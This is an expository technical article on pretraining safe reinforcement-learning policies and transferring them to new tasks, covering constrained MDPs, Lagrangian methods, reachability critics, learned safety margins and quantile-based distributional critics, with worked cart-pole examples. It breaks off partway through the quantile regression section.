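# Pretraining Safe Policies with Reinforcement Learning and Transferring Them to New Tasks

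## What it means to pretrain a safe policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, observes the result, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward in future. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep its failures, or some measured cost, within a limit.

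The two demands conflict at the start of training, when the agent cannot yet tell a harmless action from a harmful one. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues observed in *Learning to be Safe* (2020) that learning to be safe seems to require visiting unsafe states. Such visits are harmless in a simulator but not on a road. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test environments, describes the ideal as a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

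Pretraining a safe policy is a way around this conflict. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action in each situation. The agent first trains in a setting where failure is tolerable, and fails as often as it needs to. It then moves to a new task where failure is not tolerable and uses what it learned about danger, either as a policy that avoids failure or as an estimate of risk. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the first stage of training could use a simulator, a robot that moves slowly, a person standing by, or recordings of past accidents.

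During pretraining, the agent still has dangerous experiences, but in a setting where its mistakes do less harm. The approach therefore depends on how much of what the agent learns there still applies in the new task. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, suggest that much of it may, because a machine's physics is often the same wherever it goes. They compare the agent to a hiker whose skill at not falling also works on unfamiliar trails.

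### A cart, a pole and a short track

This section uses a small problem from control engineering as its example throughout. A cart runs along a short track carrying a pole on a joint that has no motor, and the agent must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. The problem comes from Barto, Sutton and Anderson, according to *Cart Pole*, Gymnasium's documentation of a standard software version. In that version, a run ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or when 500 steps have passed. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues use a variant in which the strength of the push varies continuously and the cart must also travel to a goal position on the track. The pole falls if the agent pushes at random or doesn't push at all, so the cart has no safe "off" position and is more like a drone than a factory arm in this respect.

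The *state* $s$ consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The *action* $a$ is the push. The *dynamics* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The standard version gives a reward of 1 at every step, while the variant with goals gives 1 when the cart is within 5 centimetres of the goal and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one run from start to finish.

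The agent maximises the *return*, the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, rather than the next reward alone. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now, and one 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent. Future falls are discounted in the same way, so the agent has little reason to prevent one that is 500 steps away.

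To choose well now, the agent needs an estimate of what comes later. A *critic* is a learned function that supplies one:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\big|\; \text{start with } (s,a),\ \text{then follow } \pi\,\big]$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. Training moves the critic's estimate for each step towards the reward received there plus $\gamma$ times the estimate for the next step. Over many updates, the effect of a fall spreads back to the estimates for the states that led to it. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher estimates. A safety critic works in much the same way, with danger in place of reward.

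The steps go into a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions from which training takes random batches. Methods that can train one policy on transitions produced by another are *off-policy*. Two-phase methods often rely on this, because an old, cautious policy may produce much of the data that a new policy learns from in the new task.

A state is *viable* if some policy can still avoid failure permanently from there. Suppose the pole leans 11 degrees and is swinging outwards so fast that no push will bring it back. This state is not viable, even though the pole has not yet crossed the 12-degree limit that defines failure. The agent has to act while the state is still viable. A sensor that detects only whether the pole has fallen responds too late for this, so the agent needs to forecast failure.

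### Costs, budgets and the price of a fall

The simplest way to discourage falls is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei raise two objections to this in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym. First, nobody can work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty that produces a safe policy at the optimum does not make the agent safe during training.

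They propose instead to keep safety apart from reward, in a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), a formalism that they credit to Altman's 1999 book. By 2025 it was common enough for Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, to build their account of the field on it. A CMDP adds to the ordinary problem a *cost* $c$, a separate signal that marks unsafe events, and a budget $d$. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, state the objective as

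$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

$J_r(\pi)$ denotes the first expectation and $J_c(\pi)$ the second. A policy is safe if $J_c(\pi) \le d$, and the best policy is the safe one with the highest $J_r(\pi)$.

For the cart, suppose the cost is 1 on the step when the pole falls or the cart leaves the track, and 0 on every other step. Failure ends the episode, so without discounting the expected cost is the probability of failing, and a budget of 0.05 permits one failed episode in twenty. A designer could instead assign a cost of 1 to every step the cart spends within 20 centimetres of either end. The budget then limits time near the edge, where a few steps do no harm. Yang and colleagues use the budget in this looser sense, over a whole episode. With either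 cost, the constraint limits only the average, so a policy that is harmless in most episodes and disastrous in a few can still satisfy it. Researchers choose their safety critics, and use critics that estimate a whole distribution of outcomes, largely to address that weakness.

The usual way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method. The agent maximises $J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$, where the multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of cost above the budget $d$. Between policy updates, the method measures the cost and adjusts the multiplier, $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d))$, with a small step size $\eta$. While the cost exceeds the budget, $\lambda$ rises and failures are penalised more heavily; once the cost drops below the budget, $\lambda$ falls and reward has more influence on the policy again. If the process settles,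 $\lambda$ is just large enough to keep the policy within its budget. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as a learned price of constraint violation.

The problem is that the multiplier $\lambda$ rises only after the agent has exceeded its budget. Suppose the untrained cart fails in every episode, the budget is 0.05, $\lambda$ starts at zero and $\eta$ is 0.01. Each update then adds 0.0095 to $\lambda$, so after a hundred updates, each based on several falls, $\lambda$ is still below 1. A penalty that small changes little when returns can reach dozens of points. Later, the delay makes the penalty too strong. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which the multiplier first penalises too weakly and then overshoots, so the agent alternates between violations and excessive caution.

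Researchers have damped the multiplier's swings with methods from control engineering. The basic rule only accumulates past errors. In 2020, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recounts, Stooke and colleagues added terms that respond to how far the cost currently exceeds its limit and how that excess is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. Even with these changes, the multiplier still responds to costs that the agent has already incurred.

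In simulated navigation tasks, Yang and colleagues trained a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic, a widely used off-policy algorithm, from scratch. In the two simpler tasks, it broke the safety constraint early on and became safe later. In the hardest task, where the dangerous areas moved between episodes, it never became safe. So even at the end of training, the method is safe only if it converges well.

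*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) gives the stricter standard that a deployed learner would have to meet. The constraint $J_c(\pi_n) \le d$ must hold in every episode $n$, where $\pi_n$ is the policy in that episode. Reward may be suboptimal during learning. The Lagrangian method suits pretraining, where early falls are acceptable, but an agent in the new task needs some protection before its first step.

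### Four ways in which a new task can differ

The task or tasks used in pretraining are the *source*, and the new one is the *target*. Srinivasan and colleagues describe each by its states, actions, dynamics $P$, reward $r$, distribution of starting states $\mu$, and an indicator $\mathcal{I}(s)$ that equals 1 in a failed state. In their notation, $P$, $r$ and $\mu$ can differ between source and target, but $\mathcal{I}$ is the same in both. If $\mathcal{I}$ can change too, there are four kinds of change, and each threatens pretrained safety differently.

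The target task may change the reward or goal. For example, the cart learned to balance near the centre and must now travel to a mark 1.5 metres to the right. The physics and limits are unchanged, so a correct estimate of the risk in a given state stays correct, provided that the same policy acts afterwards. But the cart now visits different states, and a goal close to the end of the track draws it into a region that pretraining may hardly have covered. Ray and colleagues conjecture that costs transfer between tasks better than rewards do, since a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building. They argue for this but don't test it with a transfer experiment.

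**Starting states and layout.** Every pretraining episode began with the cart at the centre and the pole upright, but the target task begins with the cart near the end of the track and the pole already leaning. A push that prevents failure may exist, but the policy has never practised it. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues chose the opposite order, which is easier. Their simulator starts pretraining episodes anywhere and second-phase episodes close to a single state. A change of layout poses a similar problem. For example, the track might have a movable barrier whose distance the agent observes. Hitting the barrier is a failure in both tasks, but it stands somewhere new in the target task.

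The target task's **dynamics** may differ from those in pretraining, for example because the cart carries a heavier pole or its wheels drag. The same push from the same state then leads to a different next state, so a risk estimate can be wrong even for states that pretraining covered thoroughly. This is the usual difficulty in moving from a simulator to a real machine. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) identifies it as a cause of lost performance and new safety risks. In *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017), Held, McCarthy and colleagues imitated it by cutting a simulated robot's masses and damping by factors of 10 to 100 after pretraining. On the real robot, friction was much greater than in the simulator, and they had to raise the policy's motor commands by 30 per cent. Wendl and colleagues assume that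 the real dynamics differ from the simulator's by no more than a known bound, and require the pretrained policy to stay within budget under all dynamics within that bound. Their safety guarantee depends on the bound being correct.

**What counts as failure.** The two versions of cart-pole above define failure differently. Gymnasium ends an episode when the pole leans 12 degrees, whereas Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues allow 0.41 radians, or about 23 degrees. A policy pretrained under the wider limit might let the pole lean 15 degrees before catching it. It would never fail in the source task but would fail in a target task with the 12-degree limit, even if the cart and goal were the same. A smaller safety budget has a similar effect, because a policy that only just met the old budget would exceed the new one.

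Yang and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, any policy that is safe in the source task is also safe in the target task, whatever the new reward. Both tasks must have the same actions, the target's budget must be no tighter than the source's, and a mapping from target states to source states must preserve expected costs. For the cart with a goal, the mapping would delete the goal position and keep the four numbers relevant to falling. The theorem covers the first kind of change, but the others must be studied largely by experiment. Yang and colleagues also warn that the source may provide no useful safety information once the cost function or the distribution of trajectories changes.

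### From safe exploration to two-phase methods

Researchers developed the parts of this idea before combining them. In 2008 Hans and colleagues paired a learned safety function with a backup policy for returning an industrial plant from a critical state, and surveys by Pecka and Svoboda (2014) and by García and Fernández (2015) classified the early approaches to safe exploration. Held and colleagues then pretrained a robot arm in simulation. They started with a low torque limit and raised it as the arm's measured rate of unsafe behaviour allowed. When swirling a full cup, the arm spilled an average of 7.8 almonds per trial, compared with 18.2 without the limit. This protection came from the limit rather than from anything the policy had learned about danger. In 2020 Srinivasan and colleagues used a learned function for protection instead. They pretrained a safety critic where failures were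 allowed, then used it to reject risky actions in a new task. In 2023 Yang and colleagues pretrained a guide policy on costs alone, without the target task's reward. In 2025 Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained a separate safety policy to take over from an exploring one, and *SLAC* used a single safety reward in simulation to prepare a real robot for several tasks. In 2026 Wendl and colleagues proved safety throughout learning under stated assumptions, *Failure-Aware RL* added a recovery policy to robot manipulation, and *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* had a teacher policy intervene while a student learned to change lanes.

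## Choosing what the safety critic predicts

A safety critic can estimate danger as the total cost still to come, the chance of ever failing, or the closest the agent will come to failure. The designer has to choose among these before pretraining. Each option requires different information and makes some failures hard to see.

### Three targets and what they require

Expected cost follows directly from the constrained Markov decision process. The critic predicts the discounted sum of future costs:

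$$Q_c(s,a) = c(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big]$$

Here $a'$ is the action that the policy takes in the next state $s'$. The designer supplies the cost $c$ and the budget $d$, and the budget is usually harder to choose. In their survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) note that choosing the budget takes tuning or prior familiarity with the environment. They add that a budget above zero permits some violations, so it cannot express a rule that the agent must never break.

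Srinivasan and colleagues predict the probability of failing instead. Their critic learns from the failure indicator $\mathcal{I}(s)$:

$$Q_f(s,a) = \mathcal{I}(s) + \big(1-\mathcal{I}(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_f(s',a')\big]$$

In a failed state, the estimate is 1 and the episode ends. In any other state, it is $\gamma$ times the average estimate for the next step. With $\gamma = 1$, this would be the probability of ever failing. The designer supplies the failure label and a risk limit, which is the highest acceptable estimate for an action. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that labels are much easier to provide than constraints. It is easy to see that a robot has fallen or dropped an object, but hard to write down beforehand all the conditions that lead to it.

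The worst value on the future path requires more. The designer must supply a margin $h(s)$, a continuous function that is positive only in failure and rises towards zero as failure gets closer. For the cart and pole, with the pole's lean $\theta$ in degrees and the cart's position $x$, one choice is

$$h(s) = \max\!\left(\frac{|\theta|}{12},\ \frac{|x|}{2.4}\right) - 1$$

This margin is −1 when the pole is upright and the cart is at the centre, −0.5 when either quantity is halfway to its limit, and positive once the cart has failed. A reachability critic predicts the largest margin among the states that follow the action:

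$$R(s,a) = \max\big(h(s_1), h(s_2), h(s_3), \ldots\big) = \max\big(h(s'),\, R(s',a')\big)$$

The second form holds because the worst of all future margins is either the next one or the worst of those after it. If the dynamics are deterministic, the policy will fail at some point after this action if and only if $R(s,a) > 0$.

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues explain why the margin should be continuous. They first considered a critic that predicts the number of steps needed to reach a safe region. This number jumps from finite to infinite where the policy can no longer reach one. A neural network is a continuous function, so it smooths over the jump and rates some states as safe even though the policy cannot reach safety from them. A continuous margin has no such jump, and what the critic learns about one state applies reasonably well to nearby states.

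### Adding margins up or taking the worst

Suppose the agent acts only a few times a second, so the pole can move far in one step. On path A, the pole leans 4.8, 8.4, 10.8 and then 7.2 degrees, and the cart recovers. On path B, it leans 1.2 degrees twice and then 14.4 degrees, which is a failure. The margins below are for a cart near the centre, and lower numbers are safer.

| Path | Margins | Sum | Maximum | 0/1 failure cost |
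|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (recovers) | −0.6, −0.3, −0.1, −0.4 | −1.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| B (fails) | −0.9, −0.9, +0.2 | −1.6 | +0.2 | 1 |

By the sum, B looks safer than A, because its two comfortable steps outweigh the fall. B also has the lower average (−0.53 against −0.35), so the difference in length doesn't explain the wrong ranking. The maximum ranks the paths correctly and puts them on opposite sides of zero. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues reject sums because the terms can compensate for one another. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about driving. A car has to keep its distance from other traffic at every moment, and a good average over the trip doesn't make up for a collision in a single step.

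The costs being summed don't have to be signed margins. A cost of 1 for failure and 0 for everything else also ranks A above B, because it is never negative and so nothing can cancel a failure. But it gives A the same score as a path on which the pole never leaned by more than a degree, and this loses information that matters for transfer. If the target task lowers the limit from 12 degrees to 10, path A becomes a failure. Its maximum of −0.1 showed that little room remained, whereas its failure cost of 0 did not.

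### How far ahead a discounted critic can warn

The discount limits how far ahead a critic can flag a failure. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a certain failure $k$ steps ahead receives an estimated risk of $0.9^k$. If the risk limit is 0.05, a certain failure 28 steps ahead is over the limit, at 0.052, but one 29 or more steps ahead scores at most 0.047 and counts as safe. An action with a 5 per cent chance of causing immediate failure gets about the same score as one that leads to certain failure 28 steps later. A failure that is only 50 per cent likely drops below the limit at 22 steps.

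In general, the critic's predicted risk for a failure that is certain to happen falls below the risk limit $\epsilon$ when the failure is more than $\ln \epsilon / \ln \gamma$ steps away. Raising the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.99 extends this range to 298 steps. Lowering the risk limit to 0.01 while keeping $\gamma = 0.9$ extends it only to 43 steps, and it also rules out more actions whose risk is immediate but small. A critic that predicts expected cost has the same weakness.

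Srinivasan and colleagues use a discount to limit how far back the failure signal spreads. This does no harm if the agent can still avoid failure when the estimate crosses the limit. A cart drifting slowly towards the end of its track has plenty of time to turn round in 28 steps, but a heavy vehicle at speed may not. The designer therefore needs to know how much time can pass between the last moment at which failure is avoidable and the failure itself, and to choose a discount with a longer horizon than that.

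### States that are lost before they fail

In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) call the set of viable states the viability kernel. A test problem used by Yu and colleagues shows how much smaller this set can be than the set of states that have not yet failed. A point moves along a line, and the agent chooses its acceleration, between −0.5 and 0.5. The point's position and velocity must both stay between −5 and 5.

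Suppose the point is at position 4 and moving outwards at speed 1.2. Under full braking it travels another $1.2^2/(2 \times 0.5) = 1.44$ units and stops at 5.44, past the limit. The agent has broken no rule yet, but it can no longer avoid crossing the limit. At speed 0.9 the point would stop at 4.81 and stay safe. If the margin is the larger of the absolute position and speed, minus 5, both states have a margin of −1, so the margin alone can't be used to distinguish them.

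Looking one step ahead barely helps. If each step lasts 0.1 units of time, the fast-moving point first crosses the limit on the eleventh step. A check that predicts only the next state would flag none of the first ten actions, even though the violation was already unavoidable at the start. A reachability critic trained on a fully braking policy would give the first state a value of about +0.44. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues criticize an earlier safety layer by Dalal and colleagues for this problem, because it adjusts each action on the assumption that the agent can avoid a violation within a single step. That assumption fails in some states of their own cart and drone.

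The critic's prediction also depends on the policy it assumes. If the policy brakes at only half strength, the point moving at 0.9 stops at 5.62, so a critic for that policy correctly predicts failure even though the state is viable. Yu and colleagues therefore distinguish between the states from which a particular policy stays safe and the larger set from which some policy could. Improving the safety policy during pretraining enlarges the region where the agent can later act freely.

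### From Hamilton-Jacobi equations to a learning rule

Control engineers computed worst future margins long before reinforcement learning researchers did. Their method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, solves a partial differential equation to find the best worst-case margin that any controller could achieve from each state. It can assume that a disturbance such as wind always acts in the most harmful way. The usual solvers divide the state space into a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit at six variables, which is enough for the cart and pole, with four, but not for a walking robot, with dozens.

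Replacing the grid with a neural network removes this limit, but the equation for $R$ then causes trouble in training. If the cart is balanced motionless at a margin of −0.5 and its policy can keep it there indefinitely, the next state is the same as the current one and the equation becomes $R = \max(-0.5, R)$. Every number from −0.5 upwards satisfies this equation, so if the untrained critic starts with an estimate of 1, every update returns 1 and the false alarm never goes away. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) describes the same lack of a unique solution for critics that learn from binary safety signals.

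*A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) solved the problem by adding a discount. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) then showed how to use a similar discount with standard learning algorithms. Fisac and colleagues checked the results against analytic and numerical solutions and learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

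Hsu and colleagues give a reading of the discount from which the learning rule follows. Treat $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues after the next step. With probability $1-\gamma$ it ends there, and the worst margin is simply $h(s')$. With probability $\gamma$ it continues, and the worst margin is $\max(h(s'), R(s',a'))$. The average of the two is the discounted reachability target:

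$$R(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s') + \gamma \max\big(h(s'),\, R(s',a')\big)$$

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues train their safety policy with this version. Yu and colleagues use the current state's margin $h(s)$ instead of $h(s')$, which moves the calculation one step earlier.

The discount makes the update a *contraction*, meaning that it brings any two estimates closer together. Take two critics, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and apply the update to both. The term $(1-\gamma)h(s')$ is the same for each and cancels out. Taking the maximum of two numbers with the same third number cannot move them further apart, so

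$$\gamma\,\big|\max(h, R_1) - \max(h, R_2)\big| \;\le\; \gamma\,\big|R_1 - R_2\big|$$

If the critics differed by at most $D$ anywhere, they now differ by at most $\gamma D$. Repeated exact updates therefore make every initial estimate converge to the same value. For the balanced cart with $\gamma = 0.9$, an initial estimate of 1 becomes 0.85 after one update, falls below zero after eleven, and approaches the correct value of −0.5.

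But the critic then no longer predicts exactly the worst margin. On path B, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the action that leads to the last state has a value of +0.2 and the one before it +0.09. The first action has a value of −0.009, so it is classed as safe even though a fall is certain two steps later. A's first action has a value of −0.168, so A still ranks as safer than B, but zero no longer separates actions followed by a fall from those that aren't. With $\gamma = 0.99$, B's first action has a value of +0.178, which is correctly positive. However, if the cart spent longer at the same safe margin of −0.9, an action followed by a certain fall 20 steps later would still have a negative value.

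The error tends to be optimistic because the averaging counts an episode that ends early as one that ended safely. In the problems Hsu and colleagues study, the agent must also reach a goal, and an early ending counts as a success only if the agent has already reached it. The discount therefore makes the estimate more cautious, but they point out that the safety-only version has no such guarantee. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises that version's discount as ad hoc, and *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes an update that contracts while keeping the reachability meaning. A designer who keeps the simpler rule can raise $\gamma$ towards 1 during training and treat values somewhat below zero as dangerous.

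Two of the three targets are closely related. If $h$ is replaced by the failure label, the discounted reachability target equals 1 in a failed state and $\gamma R(s',a')$ in any other, which is the failure-probability equation with the label read one step later. Unlike averaging the label, averaging a continuous margin can hide failures. If an action leads to a margin of −0.9 four times out of five and +0.2 the fifth time, the average is −0.68, which looks very safe even though the action fails 20 per cent of the time. Averaging a 0/1 label would give 0.2, the correct probability. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming deterministic dynamics, and Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues estimate the whole distribution of $R$ instead of its average.

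### Combining the worst margin with a task

Fisac and colleagues sought the safest possible policy. Such a policy acts to increase its distance from failure even when that distance is already large, which interferes with any other task. Yu and colleagues wanted a single policy that was safe and also earned reward. They applied the reachability equation to the agent's current policy and maximised reward subject to $R \le 0$ in every starting state from which safety is possible. Since the constraint applies to each state separately, the Lagrange multiplier becomes a learned function of the state.

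For the point on a line, the safe set they learned closely matched the numerical solution. They also trained a simulated quadrotor to follow a circle while keeping its height between 0.5 and 1.5, although parts of the circle lay outside that band. Over five runs, their method learned to track the circle inside the band without violations. A Lagrangian method with cumulative costs and a method with a fixed penalty earned more reward but kept leaving the band. With a method based on a hand-designed barrier function, the quadrotor stayed inside the band but mostly moved horizontally and tracked the circle badly.

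These results describe the policy at the end of training. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their agent explores the edge of the safe set and commits more violations early on, which is not a major drawback in pretraining.

A more serious problem for pretraining is that the discounted target spreads information about a failure back by only one step per update. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a simulated humanoid robot in three tasks: walking on flat ground, walking on rough ground, and avoiding moving obstacles. A critic trained with the one-step target rated as safe 49 to 60 per cent of the states from which the robot went on to fail. The paper's alternative target takes the largest margin over a random number of recorded future steps, often dozens, before relying on the critic's own estimate. A critic trained with this target rated 0.2 to 6.5 per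 cent of such states as safe.

The slow spread seems to matter more here than the discount, because a one-step version of their method without the usual discount did about as badly, at 47 to 60 per cent. But Chen and colleagues trained the main method for only 2,000 updates, and longer training might have helped the one-step critic catch up. The advantage also shrank on a real robot. There the multi-step critic missed 20 per cent of the states that led to a loss of balance and 31 per cent of those in the obstacle task, while the one-step critic missed 45 and 72 per cent. Chen and colleagues evaluated critics for fixed policies and did not use them to train a safer policy.

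### When nobody can write the margin

The obvious objection to reachability critics is that a good margin is hard to write. Even the cart's margin uses an arbitrary scaling. It divides the lean by 12 degrees and the position by 2.4, which makes one degree of lean equivalent to 0.2 units of track, and nothing in the physics requires this. A different scaling would keep the same failure boundary but change which near misses count as worst and how strongly the discount distorts them.

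Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues think the requirement is modest because robots have sensors and often software that estimates their state. This is convincing for falls and collisions, but less so for a household robot that must not spill coffee or pull a stack of dishes out of a cupboard. A camera can show that a spill has happened, but no standard sensor measures how close the robot is to causing one.

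One option is to give up the margin and use failure labels. This is often sensible, but failure labels don't record near misses. Another is to learn the margin from labelled examples. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) do this in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. They first train a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how that list changes with each action. They then train a classifier on latent states from images labelled safe or failed, and use its output as the margin. Training pushes the output to one side of zero for failed images and to the other for safe ones, with a gap between them.

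With a learned margin and a learned dynamics model, the agent can train entirely on the model's predictions. It starts from recorded images, predicts the results of its actions, and updates a reachability critic with the same kind of discounted target. In a simulated driving test, Nakamura and colleagues limited each predicted run to 25 steps so that the predictions would not drift too far from the recorded data. The agent needs recordings of failures, or at least of enough varied behaviour to predict them, but it does not have to cause new spills while it trains the critic.

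Their demonstration with a bag of sweets also illustrates viability. If a robot arm pulls the bottom of an open bag upwards too quickly, the sweets will come out whatever it does next, even though none has left the bag yet. The learned filter corrected a human operator's movements only when they would have caused a spill. It also worked with bag colours and backgrounds that were not in its training data. In quantitative tests, the filter's failure detector reached an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 would mean no missed failures and no false alarms. The filter cut safety failures by 63.6 per cent compared with an unfiltered policy that had learned by imitation.

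A learned margin is still weaker than a measured one. Once an image's score is far enough on the correct side of zero, training does not reward the classifier for moving it further, so a score twice as low need not mean twice the distance from a spill. Nakamura and colleagues also state that any assurance holds only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes how, in situations poorly covered by those data, the world model may wrongly predict a harmless future, and the filter can then miss even a type of failure that appeared in its training. This is a serious limitation for pretraining, since a new task is likely to produce such situations.

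Learned margins have an advantage over hand-written ones when the definition of failure changes. In *AnySafe* (2025), the user gives the robot an image of what it must avoid, and the method treats a latent state as a failure if its similarity to that image exceeds a calibrated threshold. During training, the method uses images from the world model's data as constraints, so the critic learns to take the constraint as an input. The robot can then adapt to a new constraint at run time, provided that the world model represents the relevant difference between images.

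### Matching the target to the problem

A designer can use different targets in different states. Once failure is unavoidable, the worst margin is a poor guide, because it is the same whether a robot spends one step in a dangerous area or a hundred. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore keeps the agent in the safe set where possible, and elsewhere minimises the discounted sum of costs, which reflects both the size and the number of violations. Yu and colleagues show that reachability can also handle a budget. If the state includes the remaining budget, the margin can be the negative of that amount, which becomes positive when the agent exceeds the budget.

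| Problem | Suitable target | What the designer supplies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small harms that add up, such as wear or time near the edge of the track | Expected discounted cost | A cost and a budget | A severe moment can disappear in a good average |
| A failure that is easy to recognise but hard to measure in advance, such as a dropped object | Discounted failure probability | A failure label and a risk limit | Near misses are invisible and distant failures look unlikely |
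| A hard limit with a measurable distance, such as a pole's lean or a drone's height | Worst margin (reachability) | A continuous margin, positive only in failure | Discounting, or averaging over random outcomes, can make a failing action look safe |
| A failure that only a camera can show, such as a spill | Worst margin with a learned $h$ | Labelled images and varied recordings for a world model | Estimates can be far too optimistic in unfamiliar situations |
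| States from which failure is already unavoidable | Expected discounted cost | A cost that reflects the size of each violation | It limits the damage but cannot restore safety where no safe policy exists |

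## Estimating the worst outcomes with distributional critics

An average over random outcomes can hide rare disasters, whatever quantity the safety critic predicts. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget. The usual Lagrangian multiplier cannot correct this because it depends only on the gap between the mean and the budget, so it would penalise this policy no more than one that costs 10 every time.

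A distributional critic estimates the whole range of possible outcomes. The designer can then limit the *tail mean*, the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of them. Many papers call this conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For the policy above, the tail mean over the worst tenth of episodes is 100, which is over budget.

Suppose the cart's pole is leaning, and a critic estimates how many steps the safety policy will take to bring it back to a safe region. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues rejected this count as a training target, but it makes a simple example. The critic predicts ten equally likely values: 12, 14, 15, 17, 20, 22, 25, 31, 48 and 96. Their mean is 30. The mean of the worst tenth is 96, and the mean of the worst three tenths is $(31 + 48 + 96)/3 = 58.3$. With $\alpha = 1$, the tail includes all ten values, so its mean is also 30.

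More steps are worse, so the bad tail here is the upper one, as it is for costs and for the worst margins that a reachability critic predicts. For returns it is the lower one, and a designer who averaged the top values by mistake would judge a policy by its luckiest runs.

The fraction $\alpha$ also has to be small enough. The earlier action has a margin of −0.9 four times out of five and +0.2 the fifth time. The worst fifth of outcomes average +0.2, which reveals the failure, but the worst three tenths average −0.17, which hides it again. The average turns negative once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.24.

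### Learning quantiles from samples

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, introduced the quantile critic that most later safety methods build on. For each state and action it outputs $N$ numbers $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$, called atoms, and gives each a probability of $1/N$. Atom $i$ estimates the value at cumulative probability

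$$\tau_i = \frac{2i-1}{2N}$$

With ten atoms, these probabilities are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, so the 96 in the example means that about 95 per cent of recoveries take at most 96 steps. Dabney and colleagues proved that these midpoints give the closest fit possible with $N$ equally weighted atoms, measured by the area between the true and estimated cumulative curves. An earlier method fixed the positions of the atoms and learned their probabilities, so its designer had to specify the range of outcomes beforehand. Learning the positions removes that requirement, which helps when nobody knows how severe a failure will be.

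Training uses *quantile regression*. For a sampled outcome $z$ and an atom $\theta$, the loss is

$$\rho_\tau(u) = u\,\big(\tau - \mathbf{1}[u<0]\big), \qquad u = z - \theta$$

where $\mathbf{1}[u<0]$ is 1 if the outcome falls below the atom and 0 otherwise. An estimate that is too low has a loss of $\tau$ times the error, and one that is too high has a loss of $1-\tau$ times the error. (Dabney and colleagues swap the two weights in their verbal description, but their formula agrees with the one in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019).) For the atom at 0.95, guessing 10 steps too few gives a loss of 9.5, while guessing 10 too many gives only 0.5.

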